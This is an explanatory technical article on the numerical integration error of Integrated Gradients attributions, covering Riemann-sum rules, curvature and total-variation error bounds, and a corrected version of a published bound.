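# Path curvature and Riemann-sum error in Integrated Gradients

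## What does Integrated Gradients compute, and why is a sum needed?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. The method compares the input, such as a photograph, with a reference input, such as an all-black image, and gives each input feature (here each pixel) a signed number. This number, called the feature's attribution, is its share of the difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs. The definition contains an integral, which in practice is approximated by a finite sum. The sum's accuracy depends on how the model's gradient changes between the reference input and the input itself.

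### From the gradient to its integral

In a linear model, each feature contributes exactly its coefficient times its value. The closest thing a deep network has to these coefficients is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the output $F$ with respect to the input features. This makes the gradient an obvious candidate for an attribution, but it describes the model only near the input, where the output may already have levelled off.

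Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one variable, $f(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is $\max(0, u)$, one of the most common nonlinear components of neural networks. This $f$ rises from 0 at $z=0$ to 1 at $z=1$ and is flat after that. The gradient is zero at the input $z=2$, so it assigns no credit to the only feature, even though moving that feature from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. Class probabilities are prone to it, so *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) explains logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

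Integrated Gradients gets around saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the reference input, or baseline, $x'$ to the input $x$. Write $\Delta = x - x'$ for the displacement. The points $x' + \alpha\Delta$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, form a straight line between the two, and the path gradient $g_i(\alpha)$ is the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ at the point $x' + \alpha\Delta$. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

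$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

A feature's attribution is its average gradient along the line times its displacement $\Delta_i$. In the saturated example, with baseline 0, the displacement is 2 and the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is one half and the attribution is 1, as it should be. A drawback of multiplying by $\Delta_i$ is that a feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution, whatever its gradient. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that, with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird receive zero attribution.

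The attributions add up to the change in output, a property that goes by the name of completeness. The proof takes two lines. The chain rule gives the slope of the output along the line, and integrating that slope gives the total change:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(x'+\alpha\Delta) = \sum_i \Delta_i\, g_i(\alpha),$$

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \sum_i \Delta_i\, g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i .$$

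Completeness gives attributions the same unit as the model's output. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) interpret a value of −0.2 to mean that the feature lowered the output by 0.2 between baseline and input.

The proof needs the derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line, not just at almost every point of the input space. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the counterexample $F(z_1,z_2) = \max(z_1,z_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The path runs along the diagonal $z_1 = z_2$, where neither partial derivative exists, so the integral is undefined even though $F$ is smooth everywhere else.

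### Why there is usually no formula for the integral

Two evaluations of the model give the total, $F(x) - F(x')$, without integration. Dividing that total among the features requires a separate integral for each one.

For a single unit, $F(z) = h(w\cdot z + b)$, the division is easy. Every path gradient is the same function of $\alpha$ multiplied by a different weight $w_i$, so the total splits in proportion to $w_i\Delta_i$. This also works for a plain sum of such units. It generally fails once a second nonlinear layer sits on top, because each feature feeds the units below in its own proportions, and the influence of those units on the output changes with $\alpha$. The integrand for one feature is then no longer a fixed fraction of the slope of the output, and its antiderivative usually can't be written down. Normalisation layers, which divide by statistics of the data passing through,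 make the integral harder still. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify the same two obstacles, activations and normalisation, in graph neural networks, which process data consisting of nodes and links.

Feng and colleagues deliberately build one exception, a graph network in which every operation is a polynomial. Its activation function is $z + \theta z^2$, so each block at most doubles the degree, and after $L$ blocks the path gradient is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical rule with specially placed and weighted sample points, integrates such a polynomial exactly, up to rounding, from $2^{L-1}$ points, so a network with three blocks needs four gradients. The network cannot use ReLU, ordinary normalisation or the final conversion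 to probabilities, because they are not polynomials.

A second exception, which Feng and colleagues credit to Hesse and colleagues, covers networks without additive bias terms whose output scales with the input, $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for positive $\alpha$. The gradient of such a function is constant along any ray from the origin, so with a zero baseline, one gradient at the input replaces the integral. This shortcut does not apply to other baselines.

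Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) observed in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the line, so one gradient per piece gives the exact integral. They write that the integral for complex networks had previously only been approximated. The line can have thousands of pieces even for small image classifiers, so computing the integral exactly may take far more computation than approximating it.

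Without a formula, there is often no exact value to compare an approximation with. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) addresses a related problem, dividing a network's output among routes through its layers, and has to use its own result at 512 steps as the reference for smaller step counts.

### Four sums

The usual substitute divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal steps and averages the path gradient over a few points. Every point costs one forward and one backward pass through the model, and this is why the number of steps matters. Four rules are in common use:

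$$\text{left:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} g_i\!\left(\frac kn\right) \qquad\qquad \text{right:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i\!\left(\frac kn\right)$$

$$\text{midpoint:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i\!\left(\frac{k-\frac12}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{trapezoidal:}\quad \tfrac12\,(\text{left} + \text{right})$$

Left and right sums use the gradient at one end of each interval to approximate the gradient across the whole interval. The difference between any of these sums and the true integral is the quadrature error.

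A simple example is $F(z) = z^2$ with baseline 0, input 1 and $n = 2$. The path gradient is $g(\alpha) = 2\alpha$, the displacement is 1, and the exact attribution is $F(1) - F(0) = 1$.

| Rule | Sample points | Gradients | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 1/2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Trapezoidal | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |

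The gradient rises all along the line, so the left sum uses values that are too low and the right sum values that are too high. The midpoint and trapezoidal rules are exact here only because $g$ is linear. The midpoint rule needs $n$ gradients, the same as a one-sided sum, while the trapezoidal rule needs $n + 1$. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses a left sum by default for simplicity and compares it with the midpoint rule, which is more accurate in principle for sufficiently smooth models.

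The sum in Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper runs from $k=1$ to $k=n$ and ends at the input, so it is a right sum, although Sotoudeh and Thakur call it a left sum. The mistake is harmless in itself, but the name of a rule in a paper is worth checking against the formula.

More steps make the error smaller. In a test of a variant of the method, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that the error in the total roughly halved each time $n$ doubled. The size of the error also depends on how smooth the model is along the path, as *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes for the right Riemann sum.

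### What "path curvature" can mean

The path is a straight line in input space, so it has no curvature, but the graph of the output along it bends. Papers use "curvature" for several different things, sometimes within one argument. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) look for baselines connected to the image by a "low-curvature" path. They apply the term to the second derivative of the output along the path, to the eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second partial derivatives of $F$), to the path itself as a geodesic, and to the surfaces on which the output is constant.

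Four quantities need separate names:

- $\Delta^\top H \Delta$, the output curvature along the path, measures how fast the slope of the output changes as $\alpha$ increases.
- $(H\Delta)_i$, the feature-wise gradient change, measures how fast the path gradient of feature $i$ changes as $\alpha$ increases.
- $\|H\|$, the norm of the Hessian (its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms), measures how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance in the worst direction, whether or not the path goes that way.
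- The principal curvatures of a surface of constant output measure how sharply that surface bends, and so how quickly the gradient turns when the input moves without changing the output.

The output's curvature along the path is a weighted sum of the rates at which the path gradients change, $\Delta^\top H\Delta = \sum_i \Delta_i (H\Delta)_i$, and terms in a sum can cancel. Take $F(z_1,z_2) = z_1^2 - z_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output is zero all along the path, so its curvature is also zero. But the two path gradients are $2\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, which change at rates 2 and −2, and the norm of the Hessian is 2. A right Riemann sum with two steps gives attributions of 1.5 and −1.5, while the exact values are 1 and −1. The errors of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel when the attributions are added.

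The Hessian norm can also be large when the Riemann sum has no error. For $F(z_1,z_2) = z_1 + 50z_2^2$ the norm is 100, but on a path that changes only $z_1$, both partial derivatives are constant, so a single step is exact.

The principal curvatures come from *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), which was studying something other than sums. Near any input with a nonzero gradient, the points with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. In a unit tangent direction $u$, the curvature is, up to sign, $u^\top H u / \|\nabla F\|$. Doubling a model's output therefore doubles the other three quantities but does not change the curvature. The curvature also covers only directions along the surface, whereas a path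 from baseline to input normally crosses between surfaces, since the output differs at its two ends.

### ReLU and softplus

All four definitions assume second derivatives, but ReLU's second derivative does not exist at zero and is zero everywhere else. In a network of ReLU and linear layers, the Hessian is therefore zero wherever it exists, and the first three quantities are zero at almost every point of almost every path. The path gradient still changes, in jumps. In the saturated example above, the gradient is constant on each side of $z=1$ and drops from 1 to 0 there. The surfaces of constant output are flat pieces joined at creases, where their curvature is unbounded.

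Researchers who want to speak of curvature in such networks usually swap ReLU for softplus,

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

a smooth function that approaches ReLU as the sharpness $\beta$ grows. Dombrowski and colleagues make this replacement, and *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates the norm of the Hessian only for softplus networks, because for ReLU there is nothing to estimate. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ when $z=0$. A small $\beta$ thus keeps the curvature low, a fact that *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses in designing its activation function. But the slope rises by 1 in total whatever $\beta$ is, and a larger $\beta$ only squeezes the same rise into a narrower stretch.

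Replacing ReLU with softplus changes the model, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the Integrated Gradients attributions of the softplus approximations converge to those of the ReLU network. This justifies using softplus to approximate the exact integral. The result does not cover how many steps either version needs.

### The advice of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. Their translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they put down to the network being highly nonlinear. They advised developers to add up the computed attributions, compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and use more steps if the two do not roughly agree. The difference between the two is the completeness gap, which *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, reports as a percentage of the true change in output.

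The check tests only the total, not the individual attributions, so it can mislead. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured mean errors of about 24 to 45% in the attributions at step counts chosen this way. Lundstrom and colleagues nevertheless repeated the figure of 20 to 300 steps in 2022. In practice, step counts vary more widely. Choi and colleagues use 15 steps by default, and *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* finds 64 ample for its image model. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a language model, uses 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five others.

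## How does curvature along the path bound the error?

A right sum treats the path gradient as constant within each interval, so its error comes from changes in the gradient between sample points. A bound on the gradient's rate of change therefore bounds the error.

### From one interval to the whole path

Take the interval from $(k-1)/n$ to $k/n$. The right sum uses the value at the right end, $g_i(k/n)$, in place of $g_i(\alpha)$. By the mean-value theorem, the difference between the two is the distance between the points times the derivative at some point $c$ between them:

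$$g_i\!\left(\tfrac kn\right) - g_i(\alpha) = \left(\tfrac kn - \alpha\right) g_i'(c).$$

The point $c$ is unknown and varies with $\alpha$, but $|g_i'(c)|$ can't exceed $M_i$, the maximum of $|g_i'|$ on the whole path. The error on this interval is then at most

$$M_i \int_{(k-1)/n}^{k/n} \left(\tfrac kn - \alpha\right) d\alpha = \frac{M_i}{2n^2}.$$

The integral is the area of a right triangle whose two legs both have length $1/n$. Adding up $n$ intervals gives $M_i/(2n)$, and multiplying by the displacement of feature $i$ gives the bound on its attribution:

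$$|\text{error}_i| \le \frac{|\Delta_i|\, M_i}{2n}.$$

Bedrossian's *Numerical integration for AMSC 460 Lecture 1* applies the same theorem to the left sum, where the only change is that the distance is measured in the other direction. Harvard University's *Lecture 8* gives the bound for an interval of any length and notes that it also holds for the midpoint rule. Half that bound is enough for the midpoint rule, because no point is more than half a step from its sample.

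Curvature enters through $M_i$. A small increase $d\alpha$ moves the input by $\Delta\,d\alpha$ and so changes the gradient by $H\Delta\,d\alpha$. Ramsauer (2026), in *What Input×Gradient Misses*, writes out this chain rule, which makes $g_i'$ equal to the feature-wise gradient change $(H\Delta)_i$. Let $L$ be the largest Hessian norm on the segment. Since $H$ stretches a vector by at most $L$, and no component of a vector is larger than its length,

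$$|\text{error}_i| \le \frac{|\Delta_i|\,\max_\alpha |(H\Delta)_i|}{2n} \le \frac{L\|\Delta\|^2}{2n}.$$

Ramsauer also derives an exact formula that makes a good check. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i\, g_i(1) - \Delta_i\int_0^1 \alpha\,(H\Delta)_i\, d\alpha .$$

The first term on the right is the gradient at the input times the displacement, which is the right sum with a single step, so the second term is the amount by which the one-step sum overshoots. If $(H\Delta)_i$ is constant, the integral is half that constant, and the error equals the bound for $n=1$. In Ramsauer's example, $f(x)=x^2$ with baseline 0, the single step gives $2x^2$ and the exact attribution is $x^2$.

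According to lecture notes from Drexel University, the first-order bound cannot be improved for left and right sums. The error equals the bound whenever the path gradient changes at a constant rate. For $F(z)=z^2$ between 0 and 1, that rate is 2 and the bound is $1/n$. With two steps, this gives the error of 0.5 found earlier.

The form with $L\|\Delta\|^2$ is much looser for a single feature, because it replaces the feature's own displacement with the length of the whole path. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all of them move equally far from the baseline, $\|\Delta\|$ is about 388 times $|\Delta_i|$. But the looser form covers more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the product of two vector lengths,

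$$\sum_i |\Delta_i|\,\left|g_i\!\left(\tfrac kn\right) - g_i(\alpha)\right| \le \|\Delta\| \cdot L\|\Delta\|\left(\tfrac kn - \alpha\right).$$

Integrating and adding up the intervals as before gives

$$\sum_i |\text{error}_i| \le \frac{L\|\Delta\|^2}{2n}.$$

So $L\|\Delta\|^2/(2n)$ limits the absolute errors of all the features added together, with no help from cancellation.

### Steps for a given tolerance

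Solving for $n$ gives a number of steps that is sure to keep the error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$n \ge \frac{|\Delta_i|\,\max_\alpha|(H\Delta)_i|}{2\varepsilon} \quad\text{for feature } i, \qquad n \ge \frac{L\|\Delta\|^2}{2\varepsilon} \quad\text{for all features together.}$$

With $L=4$, a path of length 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the second formula gives 500 steps. Halving the curvature to $L=2$ reduces this to 250. Halving the length instead reduces it to 125, because the gradient has less distance over which to change and each gradient is multiplied by a smaller displacement.

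The saving from a shorter path assumes that $L$ does not rise. It cannot rise if the new baseline lies on the old path, because the new path is then part of the old one. A baseline in another direction may be closer to the input, but the function may curve more sharply along the path between them.

Both rules also assume an absolute tolerance. Halving a model's output halves both its curvature and its attributions, so reaching a 5% error takes as many steps as before. If halving the path also halves the change in output, a tolerance of 5% of that change also halves, so the number of steps falls by half rather than by three quarters. For a relative tolerance, the number of steps depends on $L\|\Delta\|^2$ divided by $|F(x)-F(x')|$.

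For a single softplus unit, $F(x)=s_\beta(w\cdot x)$, the formula can be worked out in full. The Hessian is $s_\beta''\,ww^\top$, and the second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so $L\le\beta\|w\|^2/4$ and

$$n \ge \frac{\beta\,\|w\|^2\|\Delta\|^2}{8\varepsilon}$$

is enough. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) proved an earlier result of this kind for the same one-layer network. Its theorem concerns Integrated Hessians, a related method that attributes the output to pairs of features through a double integral, and the sufficient number of points grows in proportion to $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. For Integrated Gradients, its proof bounds the error of one feature and multiplies by $d$ to reach the error of the total. The Cauchy–Schwarz step above avoids this separate factor, although $\|\Delta\|^2$ is itself a sum over features and usually grows with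 their number.

These formulas give a sufficient number of steps, which may be far more than necessary. The factor $\beta$ comes from the largest second derivative anywhere on the path, even if the gradient changes that fast only on a very short stretch. Sharper error estimates can avoid using $\beta$.

The $1/n$ rate also holds for variants of the method. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) show that averaging the attributions over many baselines along the same line gives one integral of the path gradient, weighted by a function $G(\alpha)$ that rises from 0 to 1. For continuously differentiable models, a right sum for this integral has an error of order $1/n$, whereas drawing the baselines at random gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many points with the right sum, but a hundred times as many baselines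 with random sampling.

However, the constant in the error bound can differ even when the convergence rate is the same. With baselines spread evenly along the line, the weight is $G(\alpha)=\alpha$, and the integrand $\alpha g_i(\alpha)$ changes at the rate $g_i+\alpha g_i'$. The bound therefore depends on the size of the gradient as well as its rate of change. For a linear model, ordinary Integrated Gradients is exact after one step, but the weighted right sum still has an error of $|\Delta_i g_i|/(2n)$. The weighted method can therefore need more steps than the ordinary one, even though each step takes the same amount of compute.

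### A published bound that counts the length twice

Choi and colleagues use a bound of this type to argue for baselines with a low-curvature path to the image. They define $g(\alpha)$ as the gradient of the class output at $x'+\alpha(x-x')$, assume that it has a continuous derivative, and state that the error of a right sum with $B$ steps is at most

$$\frac{M\|x-x'\|^2}{2B}, \qquad M=\max_\alpha \frac{dg}{d\alpha} = \max_\alpha \frac{\partial^2 F_c(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial\alpha^2}.$$

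The bound has the right general form, but its definition of $M$ is wrong. The derivative of $g$ is the vector $H\Delta$, with one component per pixel, whereas the second derivative of the output along the path is the scalar $\Delta^\top H\Delta$.

The length is also counted too many times. A derivative in $\alpha$ measures change per fraction of the path, so a longer path already makes it larger. $H\Delta$ contains the length once and $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ contains it twice, and the formula then multiplies by the squared length again. Each choice of $M$ needs its own factor:

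| Quantity whose maximum is $M$ | Length already in it | Correct bound | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert(H\Delta)_i\rvert$ | once | $\lvert\Delta_i\rvert M/(2n)$ | feature $i$ |
| $\lvert\Delta^\top H\Delta\rvert$ | twice | $M/(2n)$ | the total |
| $\lVert H\rVert$ | not at all | $M\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(2n)$ | all absolute errors added together |

On a path shorter than 1, the extra factors make the published bound too small. This case matters for Choi and colleagues' own method because they fix the distance between baseline and image, at 0.25 by default. For $F(z)=z^2$ with baseline 0 and input 0.25, the exact attribution is 0.0625 and the right sum gives $0.0625(1+1/B)$, an error of $0.0625/B$. If $M$ is the derivative of the gradient along the path, 0.5, the published formula gives about $0.0156/B$, a quarter of the actual error. If $M$ is the second derivative of the output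 along the path, 0.125, the formula gives about $0.0039/B$, a sixteenth of the error. The formula matches the actual error only if $M$ is the Hessian norm, 2.

The bound should also use the maximum absolute value of the second derivative. For $F(z)=-z^2$ between 0 and 1, the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the formula as printed gives a negative upper bound for a positive error.

Reading $M$ as the largest Hessian norm on the segment fixes these problems and turns the formula into the bound $L\|\Delta\|^2/(2n)$ derived above. But it also changes the argument, because a shorter path can lower the corrected bound far more than a smoother one. A uniform mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, lies about 194 from a black baseline. Moving the baseline to a distance of 0.25 from the image divides $\|\Delta\|^2$ by about 600,000, before any change in curvature.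 Relative accuracy may improve by less, since the output may also change less over a shorter path. A smaller error on such a path is therefore weak evidence that the path is smoother.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* gives a correct version of the bound. Its path consists of straight edges that join the genotypes of people in the training data. For an edge with displacement $\Delta_e$ and $m$ steps, the error is at most $L_e\|\Delta_e\|^2/(2m)$. The Lipschitz constant $L_e$ limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance along the edge. The smallest such constant is never larger than the largest Hessian norm, and it can be much smaller because it does not include curvature in directions that the path does not take. For the earlier example $z_1+50z_2^2$, with a path that changes only $z_1$, this bound is zero, which matches the actual error.

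The inequality in the genotype paper bounds the error in the total attribution over all genetic variants. The derivation above shows that the same right-hand side also bounds the error in each variant's attribution. The paper notes that a path through observed genotypes does not necessarily have a smaller error, and that the Lipschitz constants are not known directly.

The paper's measured completeness gaps fit the $1/n$ rate well. Going from 10 to 50 steps reduced the gap from 0.052 to 0.011 for Integrated Gradients along a straight line, and from 0.041 to 0.008 for the path through observed genotypes. These are reductions by factors of 4.7 and 5.1, close to the factor of 5 expected at a $1/n$ rate. For a third method, which gives every variant its own path, the gap only fell from 0.39 to 0.38. More steps cannot close that gap because the method's attributions do not add up to the change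 in output even when the integrals are exact.

### A straight output with wrong attributions

The difference between the vector $H\Delta$ and the number $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ decides whether a bound protects the individual attributions. The earlier example $F(z_1,z_2)=z_1^2-z_2^2$, with its flat output between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and exact attributions of 1 and −1, can be worked out for any number of steps. The right sum for the first feature is

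$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \frac{2k}{n} = \frac{2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n(n+1)}{2} = 1+\frac1n ,$$

and for the second it is $-1-1/n$. With one step the attributions are 2 and −2, twice their true size, and an error of 1% takes 100 steps. The computed total is exactly zero throughout.

All three bounds in the table equal the actual errors here. The bound on the error in the total is 0. For each feature, $|\Delta_i|=1$ and $|(H\Delta)_i|=2$, so the bound is $1/n$. The Hessian norm and the squared length are both 2, so the bound on the sum of the two absolute errors is $2/n$. If $M$ in the published formula is the second derivative of the output along the path, the formula gives zero even though each attribution is off by $1/n$.

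The example also works when the output is not flat. Adding $z_1$ to the function makes the output rise linearly from 0 to 1 along the path and changes the exact attributions to 2 and −1. The sum integrates the extra term's constant gradient exactly, so the errors are still $1/n$ and $-1/n$ and still cancel.

Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap equals the absolute quadrature error of the path integral, and they use this to justify measuring numerical integration error by the gap. The theorem is correct for the total error, because the proof sums over the features before taking the absolute value. In the example, both sides of their equation are zero at every $n$.

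### What the bound requires

The bound is a worst case, so lowering it does not necessarily lower the error. Choi and colleagues write that a lower $M$ implies a lower integration error, but this does not follow from the inequality. Two functions of one variable, both with baseline 0 and input 1, provide a counterexample. The first has path gradient $\sin(2\pi\alpha)$, which changes at a rate of up to $2\pi$. Its values at $n$ equally spaced points add up to zero, which is also the exact integral, so the right sum has no error. The second has path gradient $0.1\alpha$, whose largest rate of change is about 63 times smaller, yet its right sum with ten steps has an error of 0.005.

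For the bound to hold, the maximum has to cover the whole of every interval, not only the sample points. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates the error of a left sum from the slope at the left end of each interval. For equal steps its estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left|g'\!\left(\tfrac kn\right)\right| .$$

The bound comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which ignores changes in slope after each sample point, so the paper marks the inequality as approximate. It can fail badly when the gradient oscillates between samples. With $g(\alpha)=1-\cos(2\pi n\alpha)$, the gradient and its slope are both zero at every sample point, so the left sum and the estimated error are both 0, while the true integral is 1.

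The largest value of $|(H\Delta)_i|$ found at a finite number of points may be smaller than the true maximum along the path, so a step count calculated from it does not guarantee that the error stays within the desired tolerance.

The derivation also needs the gradient to have a continuous derivative at every point of the segment, which ensures that $|g_i'|$ has a finite maximum. The Lipschitz version requires slightly less, because the gradient may have kinks, where its rate of change switches abruptly, but may not jump. A softplus network meets this condition at every finite sharpness $\beta$. A ReLU network fails it if the gradient jumps on the path, because no finite $L$ then exists. The Hessian is zero on either side of the jump, but using that value would give a bound of zero, which is wrong in general.

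## When does a smoother path need fewer steps?

The curvature bound uses $M_i$, the fastest rate at which the path gradient changes anywhere on the path. The actual error of a right sum usually depends on a simpler quantity, the difference between the gradients at the input and the baseline. A smoother path therefore reduces the number of steps a right sum needs mainly when it brings those two gradients closer together. Other sampling rules benefit more from smoothness.

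### The error comes from the two ends

On a short interval the path gradient is close to a straight line. The right sum uses the value at the right end, so it overshoots by roughly a triangle with base $1/n$ and a height equal to the gradient's rise across the interval. The triangles add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^n \frac{1}{2n}\left[g_i\!\left(\tfrac kn\right) - g_i\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{n}\right)\right] = \frac{g_i(1)-g_i(0)}{2n}.$$

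Each intermediate gradient value is added once and subtracted once, so only the values at the two ends of the path remain. If the gradient rises on one part of the path and later falls by the same amount, the overshoot on the first part cancels the undershoot on the second.

The Euler–Maclaurin formula, which Leonhard Euler and Colin Maclaurin found independently around 1735, supplies the terms that the triangles leave out. For a smooth path gradient,

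$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n g_i\!\left(\tfrac kn\right) - \int_0^1 g_i\,d\alpha = \frac{g_i(1)-g_i(0)}{2n} + \frac{g_i'(1)-g_i'(0)}{12n^2} + \dots,$$

where the next term is of order $1/n^4$. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ gives the error of the attribution. For a left sum the first term changes sign. In the running example $F(z)=z^2$, the gradient goes from 0 to 2 at a constant rate, so the first term is $1/n$ and the others are zero.

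Since $g_i' = (H\Delta)_i$, the difference $g_i(1)-g_i(0)$ is the signed average of $(H\Delta)_i$ over the path. The leading error contains this average instead of the maximum used in the bound. A gradient that changes very fast on a short stretch has a huge maximum but an ordinary average. In the earlier example $\sin(2\pi\alpha)$, the right sum has no error because the gradient and all its derivatives have the same values at both ends.

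Solving for $n$ gives an estimate of the steps needed for a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$n \approx \frac{|\Delta_i|\,|g_i(1)-g_i(0)|}{2\varepsilon}.$$

A right sum already includes the gradient at the input, so this estimate needs only one extra gradient, at the baseline. Unlike the curvature bound, the estimate is not guaranteed, because it assumes that the steps are short compared with the distances over which the gradient changes. The gradient $1-\cos(2\pi n\alpha)$ from the previous section violates this assumption. It has the same value at both ends of the path, but the left sum is off by 1.

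The error in real networks may not follow the leading term at practical step counts. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* measured the completeness gap, relative to the change in output, for ordinary Integrated Gradients on InceptionV3, an image classifier. The gap was 0.708 with 16 samples, 0.374 with 32, 0.166 with 64 and 0.066 with 128. An error proportional to $1/n$ would halve at each doubling, but these values fall by factors of about 1.9, 2.3 and 2.5.

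### A bound that needs no derivative

The total variation $V_i$ is the total amount by which the path gradient rises and falls between baseline and input, jumps included. Within one interval, the gradient can't differ from its value at the right end by more than its variation inside that interval. The right sum's error there is at most that variation times the width $1/n$. Adding up the intervals gives

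$$|\text{error}_i| \le \frac{|\Delta_i|\,V_i}{n}.$$

This bound also covers gradients that jump. It is a special case of Koksma's inequality, which applies to the average of a function over any $n$ points (Lind, 2020, *An extension of Koksma's inequality*). The error is at most the total variation times the star discrepancy, which measures how unevenly the points are spread. The star discrepancy is the largest difference between any position $b$ and the share of points that lie below it. It is $1/n$ for the points of a right sum and $1/(2n)$ for midpoints, the smallest possible value for $n$ points, so the midpoint rule's bound is half as large. The trapezoidal rule has the same bound as the midpoint rule because it averages the two ends of each interval.

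Drager (1983), in *A Simple Theorem on Riemann Integration, Based on Classroom Experience*, arrived at the same quantity by studying upper and lower sums, which use the highest and lowest value in each interval. Calculus students at the Georgia Institute of Technology had used a program to compute these sums and noticed that the difference between them seemed proportional to $1/n$. Drager proved that for well-behaved functions this difference is $V/n$ plus a term of order $1/n^3$. The integral and any sum that takes one sample per interval both lie between the upper and lower sums.

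For a differentiable gradient, $V_i$ is the average of $|(H\Delta)_i|$ along the path, so

$$|g_i(1)-g_i(0)| \le V_i \le M_i .$$

The curvature bound is $|\Delta_i| M_i/(2n)$ and the variation bound is $|\Delta_i| V_i/n$. The curvature bound is smaller when $M_i < 2V_i$, which means the gradient changes at a fairly even rate. The variation bound is smaller when most of the change happens on a short stretch, because squeezing the same rise in the gradient into a tenth of the distance multiplies $M_i$ by ten but doesn't change $V_i$.

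The variation bound can't be halved for a right sum. Suppose the gradient is 0 up to a point just before the end of an interval and 1 from there on. The right sum then uses 1 for the whole interval, so its error is almost $1/n$.

The variation is rarely known exactly. Adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring samples never overestimates it, but misses any rise and fall between the samples. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* compares the step-to-step variation of the gradient along its two paths and describes lower variation as consistent with a smaller error. This caution is appropriate because less variation lowers the bound but can still leave a larger difference between the two ends.

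### Rules that use smoothness

The trapezoidal sum equals the right sum minus $(g_i(1)-g_i(0))/(2n)$, which is exactly the leading error. One more gradient, at the baseline, therefore removes the whole term of order $1/n$. What remains is

$$\text{trapezoidal error} \approx \frac{g_i'(1)-g_i'(0)}{12n^2}, \qquad \text{midpoint error} \approx -\frac{g_i'(1)-g_i'(0)}{24n^2},$$

again times $\Delta_i$. Doubling the number of steps now divides the error by four.

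The worst-case bound for the trapezoidal rule follows from comparing the gradient with the straight line between its values at the two ends of an interval. If $|g_i''|$ is at most $K_i$, then at a distance $t$ from the left end of an interval of width $h$ the two differ by at most $K_i\,t(h-t)/2$. The integral of this over the interval is $K_ih^3/12$. With $n$ intervals of width $1/n$, the total is

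$$|\text{error}_i| \le \frac{|\Delta_i|\,\max_\alpha|g_i''|}{12n^2}.$$

*Joint neural inference of dynamics and noise covariance for SDEs* (2026) uses the same argument for an unrelated integral, which penalizes the roughness of a fitted curve. For the midpoint rule, the argument compares the integrand with its tangent at the middle of the interval. The contributions of the tangent's slope to the left and right halves cancel, and the denominator of the error bound is 24 instead of 12.

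These bounds contain $g_i''$, which measures how quickly the rate of change of each feature's gradient varies along the path. A model can have large constant curvature and still have no trapezoidal error, as $F(z)=z^2$ shows. The trapezoidal and midpoint rules therefore benefit more from curvature that varies slowly along the path than from low curvature.

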